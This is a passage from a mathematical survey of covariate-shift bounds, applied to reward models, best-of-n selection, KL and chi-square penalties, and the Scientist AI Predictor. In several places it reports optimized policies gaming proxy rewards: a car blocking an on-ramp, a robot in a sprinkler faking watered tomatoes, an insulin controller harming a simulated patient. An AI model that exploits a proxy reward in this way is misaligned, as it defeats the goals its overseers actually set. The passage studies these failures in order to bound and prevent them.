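and choosing $r=\sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$ gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\sqrt{L\varepsilon}$. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the deployment average is at most 0.01.

A common alternative adds $L$ times the *Wasserstein distance* to $\varepsilon$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move training queries to turn them into deployment queries. Here it is 0.25, so the bound is $\varepsilon+0.25L$. Adcock and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind don't go to zero no matter how good training becomes.

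Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how thinly training covers the neighbourhoods of deployment queries. Let $B(x,r)$ be the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the diameter of the query space. The pair $(P,Q)$ has *transfer exponent* $\gamma$ if, for some constant $c>0$,

$$P(B(x,r))\ge c\left(\frac r\Delta\right)^{\gamma}Q(B(x,r))$$

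for essentially every deployment query $x$ and every radius $r$ up to $\Delta$. The smallest such $\gamma$ is the most informative. If the density ratio has an upper limit, $\gamma=0$. If deployment is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the training density is proportional to $|x|^\gamma$, the exponent is $\gamma$. If training queries fill $d_P$ dimensions evenly and deployment queries fill only $d_Q$ of them, it is $d_P-d_Q$, which is 1 for the line in the square. If some deployment queries lie outside the training support, it is infinite.

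For losses that change gradually, the argument with the strip extends to any transfer exponent and gives a bound of order $\varepsilon^{1/(1+\gamma)}$. Kpotufe and Martinet ask a different question, which is how well the best possible learner can do with $n$ training examples when the correct function is as unfavourable as their assumptions allow. In a simple case, the true probability of "yes" changes at most in proportion to distance, and deployment queries fill $d$ dimensions evenly. With training data alone, the average excess zero-one loss in deployment then falls like

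$$n^{-1/(2+d+\gamma)}.$$

Increasing the exponent $\gamma$ slows the rate just as adding dimensions does. With $d=2$ and $\gamma=0$, halving the excess takes 16 times as much data, and with $\gamma=2$ it takes 64 times as much. In the second case, a million training examples are about as useful as 10,000 deployment examples, ignoring constants. Even a learner that knows $P$ and $Q$ exactly can't improve the rate, so better density-ratio estimates wouldn't help. A nearest-neighbour method without importance weights achieves this rate.

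The transfer exponent depends on the worst deployment query, so it does not reflect how many queries are affected. In a square, a training density that vanishes at a single point can have the same exponent as one that vanishes along a line. *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* instead divides the deployment region into cells of width about $r$, adds up the ratios $Q/P$ for all cells, and measures how fast the sum grows as $r$ shrinks. If both densities have a transfer exponent of 3, the aggregate exponent is 3 for the point and 4 for the line.

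Queries outside the training support need another change to the bound. In *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift*, Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues (2024) let nearby training queries substitute for a missing one if the correct yes/no decision is certain to be the same. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.9 at some query and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Their rule then accepts substitutes within a distance of 0.2. This can explain why a classifier trained on photographs also works on drawings, which never occur in training. The rule guarantees only that the correct decision is the same, since the correct probability may be different at the substitute.

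### Deployment near a surface, and unbounded queries

In practice, deployment queries may lie close to a lower-dimensional surface without lying exactly on it. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, assume that training inputs fill $D$ dimensions and deployment inputs lie within a distance $\rho$ of a smooth $d$-dimensional surface. The correct function has smoothness $\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ means a smoother function. With $n_P$ training and $n_Q$ deployment examples, define

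$$n_{\text{eff}}=n_P^{(2\beta+d)/(2\beta+D)}+n_Q.$$

If the assumptions hold over the whole deployment region and $\rho$ is well below $n_{\text{eff}}^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, the average squared error falls like $n_{\text{eff}}^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, as if the inputs were exactly on the surface. When $\rho$ is above that threshold, the error falls like $(n_P+n_Q\rho^{d-D})^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$.

Suppose $D=10$, $d=2$, $\beta=1$ and $\rho=0.01$. Density ratios are then of order $10^{16}$. With a million training examples and no deployment examples, the average squared error is of order 0.1, the same as without any shift. Adding 10,000 deployment examples reduces it to about 0.01. The large density ratio does not worsen the rate, because training inputs surround every deployment input. Training examples are less useful than deployment examples because they have to cover ten dimensions when deployment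 needs only two.

Transfer exponents stop working when queries can be arbitrarily large. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) replaces them with the average of $p(x)^{-\gamma}$ over the deployment distribution, where $p$ is the training density. The *integrability index* $\gamma^*$ is the largest $\gamma$ up to which this average is finite. A larger $\gamma^*$ means an easier shift, unlike a larger transfer exponent.

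The index affects the learning rate because a nearest-neighbour method has about $n\,p(x)$ training examples per unit volume near $x$. Its squared error there is of order $(n\,p(x))^{-r}$, where $r=2\beta/(2\beta+d)$, but never exceeds a constant, so it is also at most of order $(n\,p(x))^{-\gamma}$ for any $\gamma\le r$. Averaging this bound over the deployment distribution gives a rate of about $n^{-\min(\gamma^*,r)}$.

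For example, suppose training and deployment inputs both follow exponential distributions, and $\beta=d=1$, so $r=2/3$. The index is the training mean divided by the deployment mean.

| Deployment mean relative to training | Largest ratio | $\chi^2$ | Rate with training data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Infinite | Finite | $n^{-2/3}$, as without shift |
| 2 times | Infinite | Infinite | About $n^{-1/2}$ |
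| 4 times | Infinite | Infinite | About $n^{-1/4}$ |

Combining training and deployment data can also give a smaller error than using either alone. When the deployment mean is twice the training mean, a million training examples give an average squared error of order 0.001, and 10,000 deployment examples give 0.002. Together they give about 0.0005, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theory assumes that each distribution's density is nearly constant over small neighbourhoods, which excludes Gaussians.

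### Original and shifted accuracy in neural networks

None of these assumptions has been established for large neural networks, so researchers have measured directly how the networks' accuracy changes under shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image classifiers on an original test set and on shifted ones, such as newly collected photographs and satellite images from later years. After both accuracies were rescaled with the inverse Gaussian cumulative distribution function, the relation between them was often close to linear. In those cases, classifiers that were more accurate on the original test set tended to be more accurate on the shifted one, whatever their architecture. The relation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue images from different hospitals.

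*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) derives such a line for a simplified model whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the last layer. If there are more random features than training examples and no regularization, error on the shifted distribution is an exactly linear function of error on the original distribution as the number of features varies. With fewer features than examples, the relation is clearly curved. Very small models make nearly chance-level predictions on both distributions, so their two errors are similar.

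In more recent experiments, Adcock and colleagues trained networks to compute the weight of an aircraft wing and to solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In both cases, the shifted error also fell along with the original error as the training set grew, but more slowly. The ratio of shifted to original error therefore rose, so a ratio measured with a small training set would have led to underestimates of the shifted error with a larger one.

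An overall correlation can also hide groups of queries in which higher original accuracy predicts lower shifted accuracy. Suppose 30% of shifted images have a misleading background. One classifier has an accuracy of 90% on the original images, 80% on ordinary shifted images and 60% on misleading ones. Another has 95%, 90% and 50%, respectively. The second is more accurate on the shifted set as a whole, 78% against 74%, but less accurate on the misleading images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) found such groups in standard image benchmarks, and they sometimes made up more than half of the shifted test set.

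Hanneke and Kpotufe use a similar example to show how a few labelled deployment queries can help. Two predictors may have the same training loss even though one of them relies on background colour. The weak modulus has to allow for the worse one, but a small deployment sample can rule it out. Combining training and deployment data doesn't always improve the achievable rate. With a convex loss and a convex model class, as in linear regression, they prove that the best rate their modulus can guarantee is the better of the rates from training data alone and deployment data alone.

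A correlation across tested models can't replace the supremum in $A$, because the supremum covers every error pattern in the class. Suppose we change a classifier on the line so that it answers wrongly whenever an image contains a mark that never appears in training. Its original accuracy stays the same, but its shifted accuracy might fall from 80% to 72% if a tenth of deployment images carry the mark, and it falls to zero if all of them do. The tested models probably avoid such failures because people trained them on similar data with similar methods, and models trained differently might not.

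The line is also specific to one shift, and finding it requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution. Its shape is a poor guide to how severe the shift is. For two Gaussians with the same spread, even the exact worst case is a straight line after the rescaling that Miller and colleagues used. Because accuracy does not depend on confidence, two classifiers at the same point on the line can have very different log losses.

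## Queries selected by optimization

When someone searches for queries to which the predictor gives a high answer, they also find queries whose answers are too high. Some queries therefore enter deployment because the predictor is wrong about them, whereas in the examples so far its mistakes did not affect which queries arrived.

The main case is a *reward model*, a predictor that scores a language model's responses. The language model before optimization, called the *base policy*, writes responses to many prompts, people rate the responses, and the reward model learns to predict the ratings. A query is a prompt together with a response, and $P$ is the distribution of base-policy responses. The developer then uses the scores to pick good responses, or to train the language model to write them, and $Q$ is the distribution of the resulting responses. The quality of any given response stays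 the same, so covariate shift holds.

Suppose that, among base-policy responses, the true reward and the reward model's error are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its average error is zero. If the developer generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 3.5, half of it true reward and half error. The mean squared error rises from 1 for base-policy responses to 3.7 for the selected response.

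### The best of n responses

This procedure, *best-of-n sampling*, has a simple density ratio. Assume that no two responses have the same score, and let $F(y)$ be the share of base-policy responses that score below response $y$. For $y$ to win, it must be one of the $n$ responses drawn, and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. Hence

$$w(y)=n\,F(y)^{n-1}.$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this formula for general response spaces. Since $F$ is at most 1, the ratio is at most $n$, so the average squared error grows by a factor of at most $n$.

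Under the base policy, $F$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so $1+\chi^2=n^2\int_0^1u^{2n-2}\,du=n^2/(2n-1)$. Similarly, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists equivalent expressions as upper bounds that also hold when there are ties. The table gives the values of these expressions, along with two bounds and the exact worst case for a loss with $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$.

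| $n$ | $1+\chi^2$ | KL (nats) | Largest-ratio bound | Chi-square bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 3.6 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

In the exact worst case, the reward model is completely wrong on the top-scoring 0.1% of base-policy responses and right on all others. This pattern would be an unlucky coincidence under an ordinary shift in topics, but it is quite natural here because a large overestimate puts a response near the top of the ranking.

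The density ratio is at most $n$ however the developer chooses among the responses, because the chosen response must appear among the $n$ draws, which has probability at most $nP(y)$. Even picking the response with the largest error every time can raise the average error at most $n$-fold. The limit is lower if the base policy often repeats responses. A response with probability $p$ appears at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so its ratio is at most $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$, which is less than 2 for $p=0.5$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses this expression to bound the KL divergence for a given prompt.

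By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average true reward of the selected responses is at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon}$ below their average score, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error on base-policy responses. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $n=100$, the limits above give a bound of about 0.07.

### Reinforcement learning

A developer can also use *reinforcement learning* to train the language model to write high-scoring responses itself, instead of selecting among its responses. This procedure does not automatically limit the density ratio. Suppose one base-policy response in a million is worthless but gets a score of 1 instead of 0, while all others correctly get 0.5. The mean squared error under the base policy is $10^{-6}$. Best-of-100 selects the worthless response on about one prompt in 10,000. Unrestricted reinforcement learning can produce a policy that always writes the worthless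 response, so the density ratio for that response is a million and the mean squared error is 1.

The usual restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence from the base policy. The policy that maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times this divergence has a density ratio proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. For scores between 0 and 1, the ratio is therefore at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. In the example, the worthless response makes up about 0.015% of responses when $\beta=0.1$ and almost all of them when $\beta=0.02$.

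The density ratio can also become very large for systems that act over many steps. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel, and the trajectory's density ratio is the product of the action ratios. Small ratios compound, as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 steps gives a trajectory ratio of about 17,000.

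The new policy can also end up in different situations than the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an AI system that controls insulin for a simulated diabetes patient. The training reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. The optimized policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

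To measure this, they use the *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later steps less weight:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

A policy's average reward is the mean of the reward function under this distribution. For a reward model that scores states and actions, $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the training distribution $P$ and $\mu_\pi$ is the deployment distribution $Q$.

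One of their constructions, which has four states, shows how a tiny change in actions can cause harm. The true reward and the *proxy reward*, which is used in training, are both 1 in the first state and both $-1$ in the second. In the third, the true reward is 1 and the proxy is $-1$, and in the fourth these values are reversed. The only decision is whether to move from the third state to the fourth, and the move cannot be undone. With $\gamma=0.999$, the base policy spends 37.5% of its time in each of the first two states and 12.5% in each of the others, and it leaves the third state with probability 0.001 per step.

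Suppose a new policy leaves with probability 0.002. In the third state, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.0004 nats per step. But the fourth state's share of time rises from 12.5% to 16.7%, so the average proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the average true reward falls by the same amount. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that essentially any penalty based only on differences in action probabilities has a case like this, where the penalized proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

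When a language model writes a single response, the KL divergence is the same for token choices as for occupancy measures, because each text results from only one sequence of tokens. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ when developers optimize agents over conversations that have several turns or involve tools.

### A guarantee from the chi-square divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on true reward when the penalty applies to states and actions together. Let $R$ be the true reward function and $\tilde R$ the proxy. Under the base policy, the two rewards have standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and a correlation $r>0$. Write $G$ for the new policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, divided by $\sigma_R$, and $\tilde G$ for its gain in average proxy reward, divided by $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. If the new policy never visits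 a state-action pair that has zero probability under the base policy, then

$$G\ge\frac1r\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-square divergence of $\mu_\pi$ from $\mu_{\text{base}}$.

The developer can measure the proxy gain $\tilde G$, and the subtracted term is the largest part of it that could be spurious. The proof reuses the centred Cauchy–Schwarz argument. Let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the two rewards, standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The variance of $\tilde Z-rZ$ is $1-r^2$, so its average can change by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ when the distribution changes from $\mu_{\text{base}}$ to $\mu_\pi$. Rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

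In the four-state example, $r=0.5$ and $\chi^2$ is 0.028. The spurious part could be as large as 0.144, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083, so the lower limit is negative, at $-0.12$. A policy trained to maximize the right-hand side would therefore stay at the base policy, where the right-hand side is zero.

A worse proxy does not give a stronger guarantee, despite the factor $1/r$, because the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, which falls from 0.63 at $r=0.9$ to 0.27 at $r=0.5$.

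The next table applies the theorem to best-of-n sampling on one prompt, with $r=0.9$ and Gaussian scores. The last column shows the actual gain if the score and the true reward are jointly Gaussian. All gains are in standard deviations.

| $n$ | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Actual gain in the Gaussian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
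| 100 | 2.51 | $-0.61$ | 2.26 |

The guarantee is best near $n=10$ and useless at $n=100$. In the Gaussian case, the true reward keeps rising, so a developer who relied on the theorem alone would stop increasing $n$ too early.

The theorem doesn't guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards even though the right-hand side can't rise above zero. The developer also has to know $r$, which depends on the unknown true reward, but a low average error on base-policy data is enough to bound it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that $r\ge1-\epsilon$ if the mean squared error is at most $\epsilon\sigma_R^2$. Minimizing over the proxy's standard deviation gives the slightly better $r^2\ge1-\epsilon$, so the spurious part is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon\chi^2}$. This has the same form as the chi-square bound for ordinary queries.

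### How the penalties performed

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings. The first was the traffic simulation, where the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, a car controlled by the policy stopped on an on-ramp, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind it waited indefinitely. The second was a pandemic simulation, where the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions. The third was the diabetes patient. The fourth was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the scores of a small reward model. The fifth was a simple game in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

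The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | $-2.28$ | $-57.38$ | $-1.33$ | $-1.15$ | $-0.93$ |
| Pandemic | $-12.26$ | $-29.57$ | $-12.20$ | $-11.17$ | $-2.65$ |
| Glucose (thousands) | $-72.6$ | $-599.0$ | $-73.4$ | $-47.6$ | $-43.4$ |
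| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the optimized policy was worse than the base policy every time. In the pandemic and glucose settings, the KL penalty on actions prevented this decline but gave almost no improvement. Most of the further gain in those two settings came from comparing occupancy measures, with either divergence. For example, the glucose result with KL was $-48.9$, nearly as good as with $\chi^2$. Using $\chi^2$ made more difference in the tomato game, where KL on states and actions reached only 6.86.

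For the language model, the two penalties gave similar medians, but the $\chi^2$ penalty was more reliable. Another AI model compared the trained policies' responses with the base policy's. It chose the trained policy's response between 52% and 54% of the time in each of the five runs with the $\chi^2$ penalty, and between 12% and 54% of the time with KL, because one run failed badly. The "true reward" here was itself a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

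The table also uses the best penalty strength for each method, judged by true reward, which a developer usually can't observe. In the traffic simulation, the $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions worked best at a strength of 0.00004. At 0.00001 it failed, with a reward of $-54$ thousand. The strength suggested by the theorem is $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is at most $\sigma_{\tilde R}=0.0002$. At 0.0002 the reward was $-1.85$ thousand, still better than the base policy, so a cautious choice would have worked in this simulation.

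The trained policies also fall outside the exact theorem because the algorithm had to estimate the density ratios, which it did with a classifier that distinguished the two policies' state-action pairs. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues capped the classifier's contribution to the reward and dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating $\chi^2$. These steps reduce the influence of the very large ratios that the theorem is meant to penalize.

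### Why a KL penalty can fail

The average error can be enormous even when the KL divergence is small, if the errors have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for *heavy-tailed* scores, where the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. For any such distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

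The construction makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$. Under the base policy, an error above a million has probability $10^{-18}$. Errors above a million average 1.5 million, so if a new policy raises their probability to 0.0001 without changing the relative probabilities of responses on either side of that threshold, the average score rises by about 150. The density ratio for the responses above the threshold is $10^{14}$, but the KL divergence weights the logarithm of this ratio by 0.0001, so it is about 0.003 nats.

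If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence close to zero keeps its average close to the base policy's. The average score can then grow without limit while the average true reward barely changes. This is consistent with the earlier KL bound, which assumed that the loss was bounded above. Without that assumption, the argument requires $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{c\ell}]$ to be finite for some positive $c$, but for a heavy-tailed loss this expectation is infinite for every positive $c$.

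A chi-square penalty would rule out this policy. The divergence $\chi^2$ is about $10^{10}$, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.87. If the error is independent of the true reward, the penalty from the theorem is $0.87\times10^5=87{,}000$, far more than the gain of 150. The theorem requires finite variances, so it would not apply if the error exceeded $t$ with probability $t^{-1.5}$, because the variance would then be infinite.

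Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution. They find the same contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when the developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold. With independent heavy-tailed errors and a true reward with a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward returns to the base policy's value as the threshold rises, so the failure isn't specific to KL. Keeping the top $1/n$ of responses gives a density ratio of exactly $n$ on those responses. The $n$-fold limit on the average error still holds, but it becomes useless as $n$ grows.

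The independence assumption is essential to the positive result. Kwa and colleagues describe an error that averages zero at every level of true reward and varies only when the true reward is between $-1$ and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from this range, so stricter selection can't raise the average true reward much above 1.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. They caution that they could search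 only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences.

Light tails alone don't make a reward model safe to optimize. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that too much optimization against small reward models lowers true reward. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors and true reward are dependent. For example, the features that produce large overestimates may also make responses worse. A bounded score would rule out their heavy-tailed construction, but it can misrepresent the goal. For example, capped rewards would not penalize a trading system any further for losses beyond the cap.

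### When selection can find a good response

A limit on the density ratio also limits how much selection can achieve. If good responses are a thousand times rarer under the base policy than a developer wants them to be, best-of-100 can't supply them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this side of the problem. Let $Q$ now be the distribution of responses that a model should imitate, $P$ the distribution it has learned, and $w=Q/P$. Their *coverage profile* is

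$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=Q(w\ge N),$$

the share of desired responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare. Lower values are better. This is the same tail probability as in the strong converse lemma.

Developers usually judge a language model by its *cross-entropy*, the average log loss on the training text. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the model, this equals KL, the mean of $\log w$ under $Q$. This mean can improve while the upper tail gets worse. Suppose 90% of prompts require an answer of type A and 10% require type B, but the prompt doesn't reveal which. One model gives each type a probability of 50%, and another gives A 90% and B 10%.

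| | Even odds | 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ | 0 | 0.10 |
| Success with 1 attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success with 10 attempts | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The second model has the lower cross-entropy and is better with one attempt. With ten attempts and a way to recognize the right answer, it is worse, because it still often fails on type B.

Chen and colleagues created a similar situation with small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. Two classes of graph, making up 90% and 10% of the total, required opposite choices, and the networks couldn't learn to distinguish them. During the final stage of training, KL kept falling, but coverage first improved and then worsened as the networks favoured the common class. Both measures predicted success about equally well for small $N$, while coverage was the better predictor for large $N$. Choosing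 the checkpoint with the lowest KL gave worse results than comparing checkpoints by estimated coverage.

A second experiment varied the length of the path from 8 to 24 intermediate steps. KL at the end of training grew in proportion to the length, but coverage didn't change. About 5% of the graphs followed a rule too hard for the networks to learn, and each extra step added to the log loss on them, which raised KL. However large that loss becomes, these graphs can't add more than 5% to the coverage profile. In an extreme case, a model fitted by maximum likelihood may give zero probability to a response that happens to be missing from the training data. KL is then infinite, but the coverage profile rises only by the response's small share.

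Two theorems connect coverage to best-of-n sampling when the developer can score responses correctly, with rewards between 0 and 1. If $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le1/2$, the best of $2N\log(1/\delta)$ attempts has an average reward at most $\mathrm{Cov}_N+\delta$ below that of the desired responses. For $N=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is 921 attempts. The second theorem shows that for any $N$, there is a reward function for which $N$ attempts fall short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. This function gives a reward of 1 only to responses with $w\ge2N$. The model produces these so rarely that $N$ attempts find one at most half as often as the desired distribution produces one. Poor coverage therefore guarantees a shortfall on some possible task, but it may not matter for a particular one.

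With a learned reward model, the two requirements conflict. Finding responses with a density ratio of 1000 takes roughly a thousand attempts, and the reward model's average error on them can be up to a thousand times larger than on the original distribution.

Cross-entropy can be estimated directly from text, but the coverage profile can't, because $Q$ is unknown. *TailSFT* (2026) instead uses the share of prompts that a model solves in $K$ attempts, for large $K$. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models with few attempts, but that the base models often catch up with many. On this view, training mostly raises the probability of responses that the base model could already produce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the limit of this process by rewarding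 models only for producing one quotation. Models that had first seen the quotation in fine-tuning quickly learned to produce it, while models that gave it almost no probability never did.

Good coverage at the start isn't always enough in reinforcement learning, because the responses come from a policy that keeps changing, whereas best-of-n always draws from the base policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a basic reinforcement learning method can make the best response exponentially rare while the average reward rises. In the paper's example, the base model produces the best response at least one-sixth of the time, but training then stalls for an exponentially long time, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty toward the base model. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a penalty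 that weak doesn't preserve coverage.

Their remedy is to measure KL from the most recent policy instead of the base model, and to update this reference repeatedly. The policy can then move far over many stages, even with a strong penalty at each one. This helps the search when the reward is correct. With a learned reward model, it removes a safeguard, because the density ratio relative to the original training responses can multiply at every stage. If the ratio doubles each time, it exceeds a million after 20 stages. The developer would then need new ratings of the current policy's responses, which is equivalent to adding deployment queries to training.

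## What the bounds imply for the Scientist AI safety argument

LawZero, a nonprofit co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the system's central component, the Predictor, and argues that a Predictor meeting them would be both accurate and safe. The accuracy argument depends on errors being rare among deployment queries, so density ratios matter directly to it. The main safety argument is instead based on a comparison of distributions over predictors.

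The Predictor takes a statement with some context and gives the probability that the statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, but a web page asserting that the Earth is flat is recorded only as someone's assertion. The truth of that assertion is an unobserved variable, and the Predictor must estimate its probability to explain the record. The Predictor is therefore trained on direct questions about the world even in fields where nearly all the data are people's statements.

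### Where the errors can lie

A prior over explanations of the world and a fixed dataset together determine a posterior probability for every statement. Let $\pi(x)$ be the posterior probability of "yes" on query $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the Predictor's answer. Bengio and colleagues, who write $P_n$ for the posterior and $Q$ for the Predictor, require a training objective $J$ that is zero if $f=\pi$ on every query and positive otherwise. They also require $J$ to be an average of losses over a training distribution that gives questions about harm a minimum share of the queries. $J$ therefore serves as $\varepsilon$, with the posterior as the benchmark.

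With this benchmark, the covariate shift assumption holds automatically, because the posterior for a query doesn't depend on how often anyone asks it. If the bridge in the earlier example closes after the developers finalize the dataset, the posterior stays at 0.99. A Predictor that answers 0.99 then has no excess loss, although it is wrong about the bridge. Bengio and colleagues say that this turns the problem of generalizing from training to deployment into one of minimizing $J$. The mix of queries makes no difference at $J=0$, but real training stops at a positive value, and an average doesn't determine which queries have the errors.

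Suppose training reduces $J$, the average KL divergence from the posterior to the Predictor's answer, to $10^{-6}$ nats. The Predictor might be off by less than 0.001 on every query, or it might match the posterior exactly except on one training query in 4.6 million, where it gives a probability of 0.99 to a statement that the posterior rules out.

### The accuracy assumption

Let $f_t$ be the Predictor after $t$ steps of training. Bengio and colleagues directly assume that there are error sizes $\delta_t$, shrinking to zero, such that the share of deployment queries with $|f_t(x)-\pi(x)|>\delta_t$ also goes to zero. From this they derive *epistemic caution*. At level 0.1, a failure of caution is an answer above 95% when the posterior $\pi(x)$ is below 90%, or an answer below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Either failure requires an error of more than 0.05. Once $\delta_t$ is below 0.05,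 all failures are therefore among the queries with error above $\delta_t$, so the share of failures also goes to zero.

The assumption already includes the step from training to deployment that one would have to prove with a density-ratio bound. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the result only concerns shares of queries, so after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some queries that are unlikely in deployment. The paper does not cover adversarial queries or corrections for finite computing power.

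The assumption is mild as a statement about the limit. Bengio and colleagues require the answer to every query to approach the posterior as $J$ goes to zero. Because there are only countably many queries, the share of queries with errors above a given size must then also go to zero under any fixed deployment distribution, whatever the density ratios are. This argument holds only if training drives $J$ to zero while the deployment distribution stays the same. If people keep searching for the Predictor's remaining mistakes, each improved version may face a new set of queries on which it is wrong.

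### A bound for finite training

The density ratio can tell us how small $J$ has to be. Bengio and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it needs two assumptions beyond theirs: that $J$ is the average KL divergence over training queries, and that the largest ratio $C$ is finite. For yes/no questions, Pinsker's inequality states that the KL divergence is at least $2(\pi-f)^2$. Together with the largest-ratio bound, this gives

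$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\pi-f)^2\big]\le\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\frac{CJ}{2},$$

where $Q$ is again the deployment distribution. Queries with a gap above $\delta$ each contribute more than $\delta^2$ to the left-hand side, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q\big[|\pi-f|>\delta\big]\le\frac{CJ}{2\delta^2}.$$

For $J=10^{-6}$, $C=1000$ and $\delta=0.1$, at most 5% of deployment queries have an error above 0.1. This bound is nearly the best possible. If the Predictor answers 0.6 instead of 0.5 on one in 20,400 training queries, and those queries are 1,000 times as common in deployment, then 4.9% of deployment queries have an error of 0.1.

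Pinsker's inequality is loose when probabilities are close to zero. We can get a tighter bound by dividing $CJ$ by the smallest excess loss that a given kind of error can have. The table gives these bounds for $J=10^{-6}$.

| Error | Smallest excess loss (nats) | Largest deployment share, $C=10$ | Largest deployment share, $C=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by more than 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Below 5% when the posterior is above 10% | 0.021 | 0.05% | 4.8% |
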